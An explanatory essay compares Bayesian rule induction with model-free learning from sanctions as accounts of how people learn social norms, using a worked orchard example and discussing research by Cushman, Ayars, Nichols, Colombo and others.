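# How people learn social rules: Bayesian rule induction compared with model-free learning from sanctions

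## Two accounts of how people learn social rules

Every group has rules about what its members may, must and must not do. Most of these rules are unwritten, but people who join a group learn them anyway, often within days. For example, a newcomer might join a group of orchard keepers who each tend a plot. No fences separate the plots, and ripe apples are within reach, but nobody picks apples on another keeper's plot. Soon the newcomer doesn't either, even though nobody has explained the rule and quite possibly nobody has told the newcomer off.

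Researchers in psychology, philosophy and computer science have two main accounts of how a newcomer learns a social rule. In Bayesian rule induction, the newcomer treats possible rules as hypotheses and weighs them against evidence, mostly about what the keepers do. In model-free learning from sanctions, approval and punishment change how good or bad it seems to pick apples in a particular place, until leaving the neighbour's apples alone becomes a habit. The accounts lead to different predictions about how much experience a newcomer needs, and in particular about how many apples the newcomer has to steal before learning to leave them alone.

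### Norms, conventions and sanctions

A social norm is a rule that members of a group largely follow and expect one another to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes two kinds of expectation that the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes. An empirical expectation is a belief that enough other people in the group conform to the rule. A normative expectation is a belief that enough others think one should conform and, in some cases, may punish those who don't. People follow a social norm provided they hold both beliefs, and how many people count as "enough" varies from one person to the next.

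In the orchard, anyone can form the empirical expectation by seeing that the keepers stay off one another's trees. The normative expectation takes a further step, because the keepers may all simply prefer their own apples, just as everybody brushes their teeth in the morning without caring whether the neighbours do.

A convention is a shared way of coordinating that people follow because others do, such as driving on the left. Self-interest is enough to sustain it, since keeping left is safest once other drivers do. The orchard, by contrast, is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each keeper would gain by taking a few of the neighbours' apples while the neighbours held back, but all would be worse off if everyone did so. Bicchieri argues that an established norm changes what people prefer in such a situation, so that a keeper who believes the others refrain, and believes they think everyone should,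 would rather refrain too. An observer who sees a hungry keeper leave a neighbour's apples alone can therefore infer a rule, because self-interest would not explain the restraint.

The line between norms and conventions is blurry in practice. Hawkins, Goodman and Goldstone point out in *The Emergence of Social Norms and Conventions* that someone who drives on the wrong side of the road fails to coordinate with other drivers and is also regarded as reckless.

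A sanction is an act of approval or disapproval that rewards or punishes someone for what they did. *How we learn social norms* (2023), a review article about newcomers to a place or culture, gives the examples of a reprimand for making noise in a library, praise for giving up a seat, and a mere smile or shake of the head. Some social scientists equate a norm with a pattern of behaviour that people enforce by sanctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two difficulties for that view: some norms carry no sanctions, and people often comply when they are anonymous and have almost no chance of getting caught.

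### Rules as hypotheses

Bayes' rule fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. In words: the probability of a hypothesis after the evidence is proportional to its probability before the evidence, multiplied by how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. For a candidate rule R and a piece of evidence e,

P(R | e) = P(e | R) × P(R) / [P(e | R) × P(R) + P(e | not R) × P(not R)]

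P(R) is the prior, P(e | R) the likelihood and P(R | e) the posterior.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the newcomer starts by giving the rule "do not pick on another's plot" a probability of 0.2. A keeper then walks past a laden apple tree on a neighbour's plot and takes nothing. Keepers would do this 95% of the time if the rule holds, and perhaps half the time if there is no rule, since people are not always hungry. The posterior probability of the rule is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.40), or about 0.32. After five such walks by keepers who decide independently, it is about 0.86, though the newcomer has not picked any apples. If a sixth keeper takes one, which is ten times as likely without the rule as with it, the probability drops to about 0.38.

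A real newcomer has to consider several possible rules. The ban might cover all fruit or only apples, and it might bind everybody or only newcomers. The hypothesis space is the set of rules a learner can consider. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, raise the contents of this space as a difficulty for Bayesian learners in a large and unfamiliar world. A rule with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior. Some of a rule learner's speed therefore comes from its prior beliefs.

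### Habits and plans

The other account comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a learner can use rewards and punishments to find out which actions are worth taking. Cushman (2013) plainly describes its two main varieties and uses them as the basis for a two-system theory of moral judgment.

Model-free learning stores a value for each action in each situation and adjusts it after rewards and punishments, without representing why they came. After each experience the value moves part of the way towards what actually happened:

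new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that picking on the neighbouring plot starts with a value of 1, because apples are sweet, and that walking on has a value of 0. The newcomer picks, a keeper shouts, and the whole episode is worth −3. With a learning rate of 0.25, the value of picking there falls from 1 to 0. A second shouting brings it to −0.75, and from then on the newcomer walks past. This newcomer had to steal and be scolded twice to learn to walk past, whereas the one who weighed hypotheses only had to watch. In *Habits of thought*, Morris (2022) gives an everyday example of the same kind of learning, a commuter who sets off on the usual route to work despite knowing that it is closed for construction.

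Model-based planning means choosing actions by working out their likely consequences from a model of the world. Cushman's example is choosing a mortgage. The options differ in only a few numbers, so a buyer can calculate the outcome of each and pick the best. Choosing a house this way is much harder because too many qualities interact. Planning is flexible but takes a lot of computation, whereas following a habit takes almost none.

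Psychologists tell the two apart by changing what an action is worth and seeing whether behaviour changes at once. In the classic experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food, eats until it wants no more, and then goes back to the lever. Under some conditions it keeps pressing, as a model-free learner would, and under others it stops, which suggests that rats have both mechanisms. In the orchard, the equivalent test would be to announce that anyone may now pick anywhere. A keeper who plans would pick next door the same day, while one who acts from habit would keep walking past the tree. Köster and colleagues think many human conventions resemble habits in this respect. They cite David Hume's example of two rowers who find a common stroke by trial and error. On Köster and colleagues' reading, the rowers have to find a new stroke the same way when the wind changes.

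Habit also weakens the objection about anonymous compliance, which applies to a person who calculates the risk of punishment. A habit doesn't depend on predicting punishment, so it should persist in an empty orchard. Since the newcomer no longer picks next door, they have no experience that would correct the habit.

Planning is different from rule induction. A planner may know only that picking here leads to shouting, without knowing that the keepers have a rule. Rule induction produces a belief about the rule, and something else has to turn that belief into action. The artificial agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) do both. They infer rules by Bayesian updating and then plan their movements around the rules they believe in.

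### Content, motive and skill

"Learning a norm" can mean at least three things. A newcomer may learn the rule's content (what it forbids, to whom and where), acquire a motive to comply, or acquire the skill to comply. In an orchard without fences, that skill includes judging whose tree an overhanging branch belongs to and moving a ladder along the boundary without knocking down a neighbour's fruit.

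People can know what a norm requires without being motivated to follow it. In an influential model by Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), one mechanism infers what a norm requires and passes this to another, which stores the norm and motivates people to follow it and to punish others who don't. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan separate the two mathematically. Each agent has a probability for each norm and a separate reward penalty for breaking it. The agent's total reward is its ordinary reward minus the penalty for each violation, weighted by how probable the agent thinks the norm is. If the penalty were zero, the agent could know the keepers' rule perfectly and still take the apples, unless it had a strategic reason not to.

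A model-free value doesn't divide up in this way. The newcomer's only trace of the rule is the low value of picking next door, which also deters the newcomer from picking there. As for skill, the philosopher Jonathan Birch has suggested that norm-guided behaviour as a whole resembles skilled action and relies on causal models of the task, while Köster and colleagues point to jazz bands and ballroom dancers, who need long practice together before they coordinate well.

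Someone may work out a rule in an afternoon but take months to follow it smoothly and without thinking. So an experiment showing that people follow a practised rule out of habit doesn't show that they first learned it through habit.

### What a learner stores, and from what evidence

People debating the two accounts often conflate two questions: whether the learner stores a rule or the value of an action, and whether the learner learns from sanctions or from other people's conduct. The answers can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

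| | Learns from sanctions | Learns from other people's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **Stores a rule** | A keeper shouts at the newcomer for picking next door. The newcomer concludes that a rule protects each keeper's plot. | The newcomer sees keepers walk past ripe fruit next door and concludes that a rule protects each keeper's plot. |
| **Stores the value of an action** | A keeper shouts at the newcomer for picking next door. Picking there loses value, and the newcomer stops. | The newcomer sees keepers fill their baskets happily at home. Picking on one's own plot gains value. |

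In both cells on the left, the shouting is the same and so is the newcomer's behaviour the next day. The behaviour differs when circumstances change. A newcomer who has concluded that there is a rule will also leave alone a plot on the far side of the orchard that they have never visited. A newcomer who has only learned a lower value for picking at one particular tree will treat the far plot as a new situation, unless it seems similar enough for the old value to carry over.

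The newcomer in the bottom-right cell could still form model-free values, even though nothing has happened to them directly. Cushman cites evidence that people build up such values by watching others and listening to advice, although the brain signals of reward learning appear weaker in observers than in people who receive the reward themselves.

The familiar contrast compares only two of these cells: a learner who infers rules from conduct, and a learner who adjusts values after sanctions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan make this comparison when they report that their rule-learning agents need orders of magnitude less experience than model-free learners do. The two kinds of learner differ in both the evidence they use and what they store, so either difference could explain a gap between them. A newcomer who watches others can collect evidence all day without offending anyone, but one who learns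 only from being scolded for their own picking has to offend to get any. Watching would probably be faster even if both newcomers stored only values.

The researchers on each side hold more moderate positions than the contrast suggests. Those who favour rules include Oldenburg, Zhi-Xuan and the philosopher Shaun Nichols, whose experiments examine what rules people infer from a few examples. Kleiman-Weiner et al. (2017) also model moral learning as Bayesian inference from what others do and judge, but their learners infer how to trade off the interests of different people.

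None of the researchers cited here for the habit account claims that habit explains all norms. Cushman gives model-free learning a large part in moral judgment but holds that it cannot by itself produce goal-directed or highly abstract thought. Morris and Cushman (2018), in *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance*, later fitted a range of rival explanations of compliance into one reinforcement-learning framework without reducing them all to habit. Köster and colleagues, a DeepMind group that includes Joel Leibo, conclude from their simulations only that some conventions may rest on habit-like learning. They don't know how large that share is, but see no reason to think it small.

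Several authors combine the two accounts. Colombo (2013), in *Two Neurocomputational Building Blocks of Social Norm Compliance*, proposes that Bayesian and reinforcement-learning systems produce compliance together. In the three-stage model of *How we learn social norms*, newcomers first watch and guess what the group expects, then correct the guess as others smile or frown at them, and finally make the norm their own. This sequence is plausible for many norms, though the newcomer in the orchard seems to have learned with very little correction from others.

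## Learning from sanctions by adjusting the value of actions

In the earlier example, two scoldings were enough to keep the newcomer off the neighbouring plot because the example assumed very unpleasant scoldings and a high learning rate. With milder scoldings and slower learning, the newcomer steals more times before stopping. The number of thefts rises further if keepers catch only some of them, or if the newcomer has to learn about each tree separately.

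### How many punished thefts it takes

In symbols, the update rule given earlier in words is

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the stored value, which here represents the sanction that picking next door has tended to bring. The outcome r is −1 if a keeper scolds the newcomer and 0 if nobody notices. The prediction error, r − V, is the gap between the actual and predicted outcomes. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the share of that gap that the learner closes each time. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old V.

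Suppose a stolen apple is worth 0.5 to the newcomer, α is 0.1 and V starts at 0. The newcomer keeps stealing as long as 0.5 + V is above zero. If a keeper scolds every theft, the values change like this:

| Punished thefts so far | V | Apple plus expected sanction (0.5 + V) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.27 | 0.23 |
| 5 | −0.41 | 0.09 |
| 6 | −0.47 | 0.03 |
| 7 | −0.52 | −0.02 |

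After n punished thefts, V is −(1 − 0.9ⁿ), so the expected sanction outweighs the apple only after the seventh theft. It also takes seven thefts if a single value covers both the apple and the scolding, starting at 0.5 and moving towards −0.5.

If keepers catch only one theft in five, each unnoticed theft moves V a tenth of the way back towards 0, and V settles around −0.2. Picking next door is still worth about 0.3, so the newcomer goes on stealing, and would stop only after a run of bad luck such as five scoldings in a row. In one sense the newcomer has learned correctly, since theft is worthwhile on balance when keepers catch so little of it. But the newcomer hasn't learned the keepers' rule, even though they may all hold firmly to it.

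If the newcomer meets 20 situations (different plots, different trees, keepers present or absent) and stores a separate value for each, learning not to steal in any of them takes about 7 × 20 = 140 punished thefts. These figures are invented. With α at 0.6, one scolding per situation would be enough, but a learner with such a high rate would also overreact to accidents. At any learning rate, storing the values separately multiplies the number of punishments needed for one situation by the number of situations.

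Sanctions are harder to learn from when they arrive late, as they often do. A keeper may notice the missing apples in the evening and be cold to the newcomer at supper. Cushman describes the standard solution, temporal difference learning, in which the learner treats the value of the next action as if it were a reward or punishment. The coldness at supper first lowers the value of turning up with a full basket. On a later occasion, that low value reduces the value of carrying the basket home, and later still the value of picking the apples. The learner never needs to know that the picking caused the coldness, but it takes extra thefts before the value of picking falls.

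### Why people shrink from harmless acts

Cushman proposes that stored action values underlie many moral judgments. His main example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody sacrifices one. Most people accept flipping a switch that diverts the trolley towards one person on a side track, but only a small minority accept pushing someone into its path. Philosophers call the refusal to push deontological, meaning that it treats pushing as wrong in itself even though it would save more lives.

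On Cushman's account, model-based planning favours sacrificing one person to save five, whether by pushing someone or by flipping a switch. Model-free learning assigns a negative value to pushing, because pushing people has usually led to their distress and to punishment, but flipping a switch has no such history. People therefore feel torn only about the push. Cushman suggests that etiquette, ritual and rules about food may work in a similar way, because they too concern types of action more than results.

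The stored value can belong to an abstract act, such as adopting the goal of harming someone. To stop a trolley with someone's body, a person has to adopt that as an intermediate goal, and it has tended to end badly in the past. Diverting the trolley doesn't require that goal, even if someone dies as a side effect. Cushman uses this difference to explain why people judge harm more severely when it is a means to an end.

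If values attach to actions in this way, a typically harmful act should feel bad even to someone who knows it is harmless this time, much as a rat that has eaten its fill may keep pressing the lever. Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012) tested this on 108 volunteers in *Simulating Murder*. One group performed five pretend attacks: they hit an experimenter's shin with a hammer (a plastic pipe inside the trouser leg took the blow), smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica handgun at the experimenter's face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. A second group watched someone else perform the attacks, and a third performed harmless actions with similar movements, such as hammering an imaginary nail or cutting a cardboard loaf.

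The experimenters had told the volunteers that the actions were pretend, and the volunteers spent a minute thinking about each one before doing it. The experimenters measured total peripheral resistance, which rises when blood vessels tighten under stress. It is mean arterial pressure divided by the heart's output, multiplied by 80. The averages below are changes from each person's resting level.

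| | Before the action | After the action | Before the first action only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend harm | 75 | 47 | 89.8 |
| Watched pretend harm | 34 | 10 | 30.7 |
| Performed harmless actions | 29 | −28 | 29.9 |

Blood vessels tightened more in volunteers who were about to act than in those who were about to watch. If the volunteers had reacted because they were imagining a real injury, watching should have affected them about as much as acting.

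The experiment has some weaknesses. Cushman and colleagues lost the physiological data of 33 volunteers to equipment failures, errors and implausible readings. The difference between those who performed the attacks and those who watched appeared in their physiological responses but not in their reported mood, which worsened by a similar amount in both groups. Only one volunteer refused to perform any of the actions, so whatever aversion the others felt didn't stop them.

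More importantly for norm learning, the experiment doesn't show where the aversion came from. Cushman and colleagues favour the explanation that hitting becomes unpleasant to children because they repeatedly see the distress of those they hit, which is different from learning from a third party's disapproval. Some aversions may not be learned at all, and Cushman accepts that the aversion to incest between siblings has an innate basis.

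The link from aversion to moral judgment is weaker still. In a separate study, Cushman and colleagues found that people whose blood vessels tightened more during a stressful arithmetic task were less willing to push one person off a sinking lifeboat to save the rest. The correlation was −0.31 among the 51 people with usable data, and it disappeared when the question was a plain yes or no. Miller and Cushman (2013) argue in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You* that people condemn harmful acts by others partly because they would find those acts unpleasant to perform. In support, Cushman reports that people who said on a questionnaire that they would be upset to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife also tended to reject harmful sacrifices in moral dilemmas, even when they answered the two questionnaires two years apart. Being upset at the sight of a footballer breaking a leg was a poor predictor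 of those moral judgments.

*Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) made a similar proposal in the same year but added a third system to planning and stored action values. This system consists of people's Pavlovian reflexes, which are fixed tendencies to approach likely rewards and hold back from likely harms. The model adds the values from all three systems and turns the totals into probabilities of choosing each action.

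Crockett also uses the reflexes to give a different explanation of the distinction between means and side effects. Planning involves following a tree of possible consequences, and people tend to stop following a branch when they reach something horrible. If the trolley kills one person on a side track, the death and the rescue of the five are on separate branches, so someone who stops at the death still counts the rescue. If a body has to stop the trolley, the rescue comes after the death on the same branch, so someone who stops at the death never gets to the rescue. This explanation doesn't require a history of punishment, so even if people follow a rule against using others as a means, that doesn't show that sanctions taught them to. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flugge and colleagues, 2020), which Crockett co-wrote, reports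 an experiment that supports a large role for stored values in learning to avoid harming others, though this is different from learning to avoid their disapproval.

### Whether an aversion amounts to a norm

Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, raised three objections to Cushman's theory. The first is that people don't condemn every action that experience has made very unpleasant, as they would if a low stored value were enough to make them judge an action wrong. Ayars imagines a man called Sam who has coffee at the same café every morning until an armed robber threatens the customers. The huge prediction error sharply lowers the value he assigns to going to cafés, and he may never go to one again. But he wouldn't think that other customers were doing wrong, or feel guilty if he went back. Ayars concludes that moral condemnation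 needs something more than a low value, and suggests that people must also recognise that the action breaks a rule.

This seems right, and it applies to social norms as well. Suppose wasps sting the newcomer at one tree and a keeper scolds the newcomer at another. If the two experiences are equally unpleasant, the update rule assigns both trees the same value. Yet most people would warn a friend about the first tree and reproach a friend for picking from the second. Even if shame feels different from a sting, V is a single number that doesn't record what kind of unpleasantness produced it, so a learner who could tell the two apart would be storing more than V. A scolding may also carry information about what the keepers expect, which the update rule doesn't use either.

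The objection is weaker against the more modest claim that stored values contribute to moral judgment. Ayars herself sketches a hybrid, in which people condemn an action when they recognise that it breaks a rule and also feel an aversion to it. Cushman limits the theory to a subset of moral norms and allows that people state and apply explicit rules. Haas (2019) is less willing to bring in rules, and argues that general valuation mechanisms can explain evidence that others take as a sign of rule-based moral inference.

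The second objection is that if punishment and distress taught people not to push, those with different experiences should judge pushing differently, and Ayars doubts that they do. About 90% of people condemn pushing the man off the footbridge, and so do children as young as three. Boys fight more than girls and see more violence on screen, so on her reading of the theory they should condemn the push more. But in an online survey of 8,778 people that she cites, men were slightly more willing than women to accept such sacrifices. The survey also found little or no difference between cultures, religions or levels of education.

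This is weaker evidence than it looks, because V tracks an action's average outcome, not how often it has happened. With α at 0.1 and a punishment of −1 each time, V is −0.96 after 30 punished pushes and practically −1 after 100. A child with more than three times as much experience as another could therefore end up with nearly the same value, provided pushing ended badly for both. Toddlers push each other a lot, so many three-year-olds could be well past 30. Ayars anticipates a reply along these lines and asks for evidence about how little experience is enough. A better test would compare ordinary children with children who had hardly ever seen or done pushing, or for whom it had usually turned out well. Ayars acknowledges that nobody had examined the very sheltered children.

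Ayars's point about unusual methods of harm is harder to answer. Cushman predicts that people will judge a typical way of harming someone, such as pushing with the hands, more harshly than an odd one, such as pushing with the buttocks. Ayars cites an experiment in which people condemned pushing the man with a long pole just as much, although few of them can have seen that done. Cushman could say that the low value belongs to a broader category, such as harming a person. But the pretend attacks harmed nobody, so in that case the low value must belong to something narrower, such as bringing a hammer down on a shin. Unless Cushman specifies in advance which category people will use, the theory is compatible with either result. The third objection is that Cushman's explanation of why intended harm seems worse also relies on unsupported assumptions.

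### Learning without stealing

The simple mechanism has three gaps as a theory of how newcomers learn norms. First, if a keeper tells the newcomer "we don't pick on each other's plots", the sentence is not a reward or punishment, so there is no r and V does not change. Second, a newcomer who never picks next door never updates the value of doing so. Third, learning does not carry over between situations, so seven scoldings at one tree leave the values for the other 19 situations at 0.

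Model-free learning also has difficulty with rules that require people to do something. Suppose the keepers expect everyone to help when a neighbour is ill, and they scold a newcomer who stayed at home. Cushman thinks that model-free learning mostly stores values for actions and not for failing to act, so it is unclear which value the scolding should lower. He uses this to explain why people judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. It also suggests that newcomers need some other way of learning their duties.

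Defenders of the account reply that people also adjust values after watching others, which psychologists call vicarious reinforcement. Ayars notes that brain-imaging evidence is mixed on whether observers show the relevant learning signals. Suppose observed scoldings do count, but with half the learning rate. The newcomer would then have to see 14 scoldings instead of receiving seven. That spares the newcomer, but someone else must still steal and be scolded, and the newcomer in the earlier example apparently learned in an orchard where everyone complied.

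Crockett suggests that people use their model of the world to imagine actions they have never performed, and that the imagined outcomes then train the stored values. A newcomer who is told the rule would imagine picking and being scolded, and update V as if it had happened. Colombo adds that reliable advice may lead people to give less weight to the feedback they observe, and that advice could either override the stored value at the moment of choice or bias the learning itself. In either case, the newcomer has to understand the advice and believe that it is true of this orchard, and the update rule does not explain how that happens.

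The third gap closes to some extent if situations share features. Suppose the value of picking from a tree is the sum of two weights, one for that particular tree and one for "this tree is on somebody else's plot":

V = w(this tree) + w(somebody else's plot)

After each scolding, both weights move by 0.05 × (r − V), so V still moves a tenth of the way, as before. It again takes seven punished thefts for the newcomer to learn to leave the first tree alone, but half of what the newcomer learns goes into the shared weight and carries over to the other trees. The second tree takes four punished thefts, the third takes two, and the fourth and fifth take one each. By then the shared weight has fallen just below −0.5, and the newcomer leaves the other 15 trees alone without having picked from them. In total, the newcomer is punished for 15 thefts instead of 140.

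This saving depends on having the right feature. If the shared weight belonged to "apple tree", the same scoldings would also discourage the newcomer from picking apples on their own plot. Artificial learners often use neural networks to discover useful features, but this requires experience. Before the first scolding, a learner who sorts trees by whose plot they stand on already has a distinction that defines much of the rule's scope.

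The remaining reply is that people use different kinds of learning for different parts of the task. In Colombo's proposal, a Bayesian system works out what kind of social situation a person is in, and reinforcement learning uses that to choose an action. His example is a visitor who keeps going back to a restaurant in a foreign country without knowing how much to tip. The visitor recognises the place as a restaurant, gets good or bad service, leaves a tip, and hears a cheerful or an angry goodbye. At first the visitor plans by predicting which goodbye each tip will lead to. After enough meals, the visitor leaves the tip with the highest stored value and no longer thinks about what the staff expect. *How we learn social norms* similarly limits trial and error to cases where watching others has given the newcomer too little information.

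Colombo offers this as a hypothesis, and it is easy to misjudge which part of it would spare the newcomer any thefts. In his model, the planner stores a probability T that an action in a given situation leads to a particular result. When that result occurs, the planner updates it by

T ← T + η(1 − T)

where η is a learning rate. Let T be the probability that picking next door leads to a scolding. If T starts at 0 and η is 0.1, T reaches 0.52 after the seventh punished theft, which is exactly when the model-free learner stopped. Planning makes the newcomer more flexible, for example when the keepers are away, but by itself it doesn't reduce the number of thefts. A better starting estimate does. Colombo suggests that the Bayesian system's reading of the situation can inform the planner's first model, so that someone who recognises a row of privately tended plots might begin with T at 0.4. That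 newcomer would need only two punished thefts, and one who began above 0.5 would need none.

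## Rules as hypotheses, weighed by priors and examples

A newcomer who already expects a rule against picking next door may never need a scolding to learn it. In rule induction, both this prior expectation and the examples the newcomer then sees can favour one rule over another before anyone explains the rules. Simple rules start with higher priors than complicated ones, and among the rules that fit the examples, those that cover fewer cases gain more support.

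### Building rules from a few features

Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, proposed a model in which a small grammar generates every rule the learner can consider. The grammar is a set of instructions for building rules out of features of a case, such as whose plot a tree stands on. The learner can join conditions on these features with "and", then join the results with "or".

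Suppose the newcomer notices four yes-or-no features whenever someone picks fruit: whether the plot belongs to somebody else, whether the fruit is an apple, whether the picker is a newcomer, and whether it is dark. The grammar can combine these into rules such as "don't pick on somebody else's plot", "don't pick apples on somebody else's plot", and "don't pick on somebody else's plot, or after dark if you are a newcomer". The grammar sets no limit on a rule's length, so the hypothesis space is infinite even though there are only four features.

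The grammar also provides the priors, because a rule's prior is the probability of building it at random. You pick one of the four features, toss a coin for whether the answer has to be yes or no, toss again to decide whether to add another "and" condition, and toss once more to decide whether to add an "or". The chance of ending up with "don't pick on somebody else's plot" is 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/32. Adding "and the fruit is an apple" takes one more toss that comes up "continue", one more choice of feature and one more choice of answer. Those have a combined probability of 1/16, so the longer rule has a prior of 1/512. Longer rules are less probable because more choices have to go a particular way, so the preference for simple rules doesn't need to be added as a separate assumption.

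Goodman and colleagues treat the odds of these choices as unknown, instead of fixing them as in the coin tosses, and average over all possible values. This keeps the preference for short rules and adds a slight preference for using the same feature twice. In their example, also with four features, a rule with one condition has a prior of 1.7 × 10⁻³ (the factors they list multiply to twice that), and a rule with four conditions has a prior of 5.9 × 10⁻⁸. If the four-condition rule uses one feature twice, its prior rises to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷.

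A learner also needs some tolerance for exceptions, since otherwise a single keeper who helps himself to a neighbour's apple would reduce the probability of the rule to zero. Goodman and colleagues assume that any example has a small chance of being an outlier, which the learner should ignore. Each example that a rule gets wrong then multiplies its probability by e^(−b), where a higher b means that outliers are rarer:

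P(R | examples) ∝ P(R) × e^(−bQ)

Q is the number of examples that rule R gets wrong, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Each wrong example makes the rule about 2.7 times less probable when b is 1, and about 400 times less probable when b is 6.

They illustrate the trade-off with nine objects, five of which belong to a category and four of which don't. A rule with one condition classifies seven of them correctly, and a rule with four conditions classifies all nine. When b is 1, the best one-condition rules have the highest posterior, at 0.234 each. When b is 6, the four-condition rule leads by 0.059 to 0.027. Going through the same examples several times has the same effect as raising b, so the learner tends to start with a simple rule and add conditions if the misfits recur. In the orchard, the newcomer could dismiss one keeper's theft as an oddity. But if keepers always pick for a neighbour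 who is ill, a longer rule that allows for illness will eventually become more probable than the simple one.

The model's predictions agreed well with people's judgments in several well-known experiments on category learning, both on average and for individual participants. These experiments support the claim that people can learn rules in roughly this way from labelled examples. They don't show that newcomers learn norms this way, because the participants were sorting objects and their mistakes wouldn't have bothered anyone else.

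### Why a few examples favour the narrower rule

In the formula above, two rules that fit all the examples equally well differ only in their priors, but the examples can still favour one of them, depending on how the examples were selected. May (2023) explains this in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* with a game over the telephone. A friend has dice with anything from six to ten sides, chooses one at random, rolls it 12 times and never gets more than a five. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but the six-sided die is the best guess. Any particular sequence of 12 such rolls has a probability of (1/6)¹² with the six-sided die and (1/10)¹² with the ten-sided die, so it is about 460 times as likely with the six-sided die.

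The same reasoning applies to rules. Suppose a rule covers a certain number of cases, which is its size, and each example of a violation is a random draw from those cases. The probability of drawing any particular case is 1/size, so the probability of n independent examples is (1/size)ⁿ. For two rules that both cover all the examples,

P(examples | narrow rule) / P(examples | wide rule) = (size of wide rule / size of narrow rule)ⁿ

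According to the size principle, when several rules fit all the examples, each randomly drawn example gives more support to the rules that cover fewer cases.

Suppose a child is weighing two rules, "do not cause this harm" and "do not cause it or let it happen", and the second covers twice as many cases as the first. The child hears of three violations, and in all three somebody caused the harm. Under the narrow rule, every violation would be of this kind. Under the wide rule, three random violations would all be of this kind with probability (1/2)³, or 1/8, so the examples favour the narrow rule by 8 to 1. If the child started by thinking the two rules equally probable, the narrow rule now has a probability of 8/9, even though nobody has told the child that letting the harm happen is acceptable. If the child later hears someone blamed for letting it happen, the child must either reject the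 narrow rule or treat that example as an outlier.

Simplicity and size often favor different rules, because a narrower rule tends to need an extra condition. In the orchard, "don't pick apples on somebody else's plot" starts out 16 times less probable than the same rule without the apple condition. If half the fruit on other people's plots is apples, each randomly drawn example that involves an apple doubles the relative probability of the apple rule. The two rules are equally probable after four of these examples, and after seven the apple rule is ahead by 8 to 1. So the newcomer begins with a broad ban on picking, and restricts it to apples only if nobody ever objects to picking a pear or a plum. The examples can come from other people's thefts as well as the newcomer's own.

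### Causing harm and letting it happen

Many moral rules, such as the rule against stealing, forbid people to do something without requiring them to stop others from doing it. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argued that the size principle can explain how children come to read rules this way. They argued against two established explanations: that emotions drive such judgments, and that people have an innate moral grammar, like the one Noam Chomsky proposed for language.

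Their explanation requires that children mostly hear about people doing things they shouldn't. Nichols supports this with ordinary experience and recorded conversations. As May summarises the evidence, adults often tell children only what the children themselves should or shouldn't do. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites a separate analysis of conversations between parents and children by Wright and Bartsch, which found that parents rarely gave young children explicit instruction about moral rules. When they did, it was typically an injunction such as "no!" or "don't!". A child who hears "don't!" gets an example of a violation but has to work out the scope of the rule alone.

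Nichols and colleagues then tested whether people draw the narrow conclusion from such examples, in experiments that the psychologist Jonathan Baron describes in a blog post, *Learning social rules* (2016). Participants learned from examples in which a person did something that brought about an outcome. They judged that other actions with similar results also broke the rule, but that failing to prevent the outcome did not. They extended the rule to omissions only when the examples included omissions.

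*Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that participants inferred the narrow rule from just one example. This is hard to explain by the size principle alone. If the wide rule covers twice as many cases, one example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1, which gives it a probability of 0.67 from equal priors. To reach 0.9, the wide rule would have to cover nine times as many cases. People who are confident after one example probably started with a prior that favours act-based rules, which forbid producing an outcome but not allowing it.

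Such a prior could be innate. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn it from other rules. Most of the rules they know are act-based, so they form an overhypothesis, a learned expectation about what kind of rule a new rule will be. Ayars and Nichols ran three studies to find out whether a few unusual rules can change the expectation:

- In the first study, participants learned either three act-based rules or three consequence-based rules, which also prohibit allowing the outcome. Those who had learned the consequence-based rules were more likely to think that the next rule prohibited allowing an outcome as well.
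- The second study compared participants who had learned one consequence-based rule with others who had learned three. Those who had learned three were more likely to expect the next rule to be of the same kind.
- In the third, participants read examples of laws that either punished only deliberate acts or also punished accidents. Those who had read about punished accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

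A calculation with invented figures shows why three rules should count for so much more than one. Suppose there are two kinds of community. In strict ones, 90% of rules also forbid allowing the outcome, and in lenient ones only 10% do. From past experience, a learner thinks there is a 0.1 chance that this community is strict. The probability that its first rule forbids allowing is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18. If it does, the community is now as likely to be strict as lenient, and the probability for the next rule rises to 0.5. After three such rules, the community is almost certainly strict, and the probability for the fourth is 0.89, before the learner has seen any examples of that rule being broken.

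The studies show that the preference for act-based rules is easy to shift, but not that people learned it, since experience could also change an innate preference. Ayars and Nichols conclude only that people might have the bias because most rules are act-based.

Overhypotheses complicate any comparison of learning speeds. If the newcomer needs only one example to learn a rule of the orchard, this may be because they saw hundreds of examples of other rules in childhood. Learning from those examples also took time, but the newcomer can reuse what they learned in every group they join.

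### Whether a rule binds one group or everyone

The scope of a rule includes the people it covers. Partington and colleagues cite an anthropologist's report that the Mbuti thought it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from villagers. Some psychologists believe that people learn such parochial norms because they automatically treat whatever a group does as a rule for that group. Partington and colleagues tested whether the size principle could also explain how people learn them.

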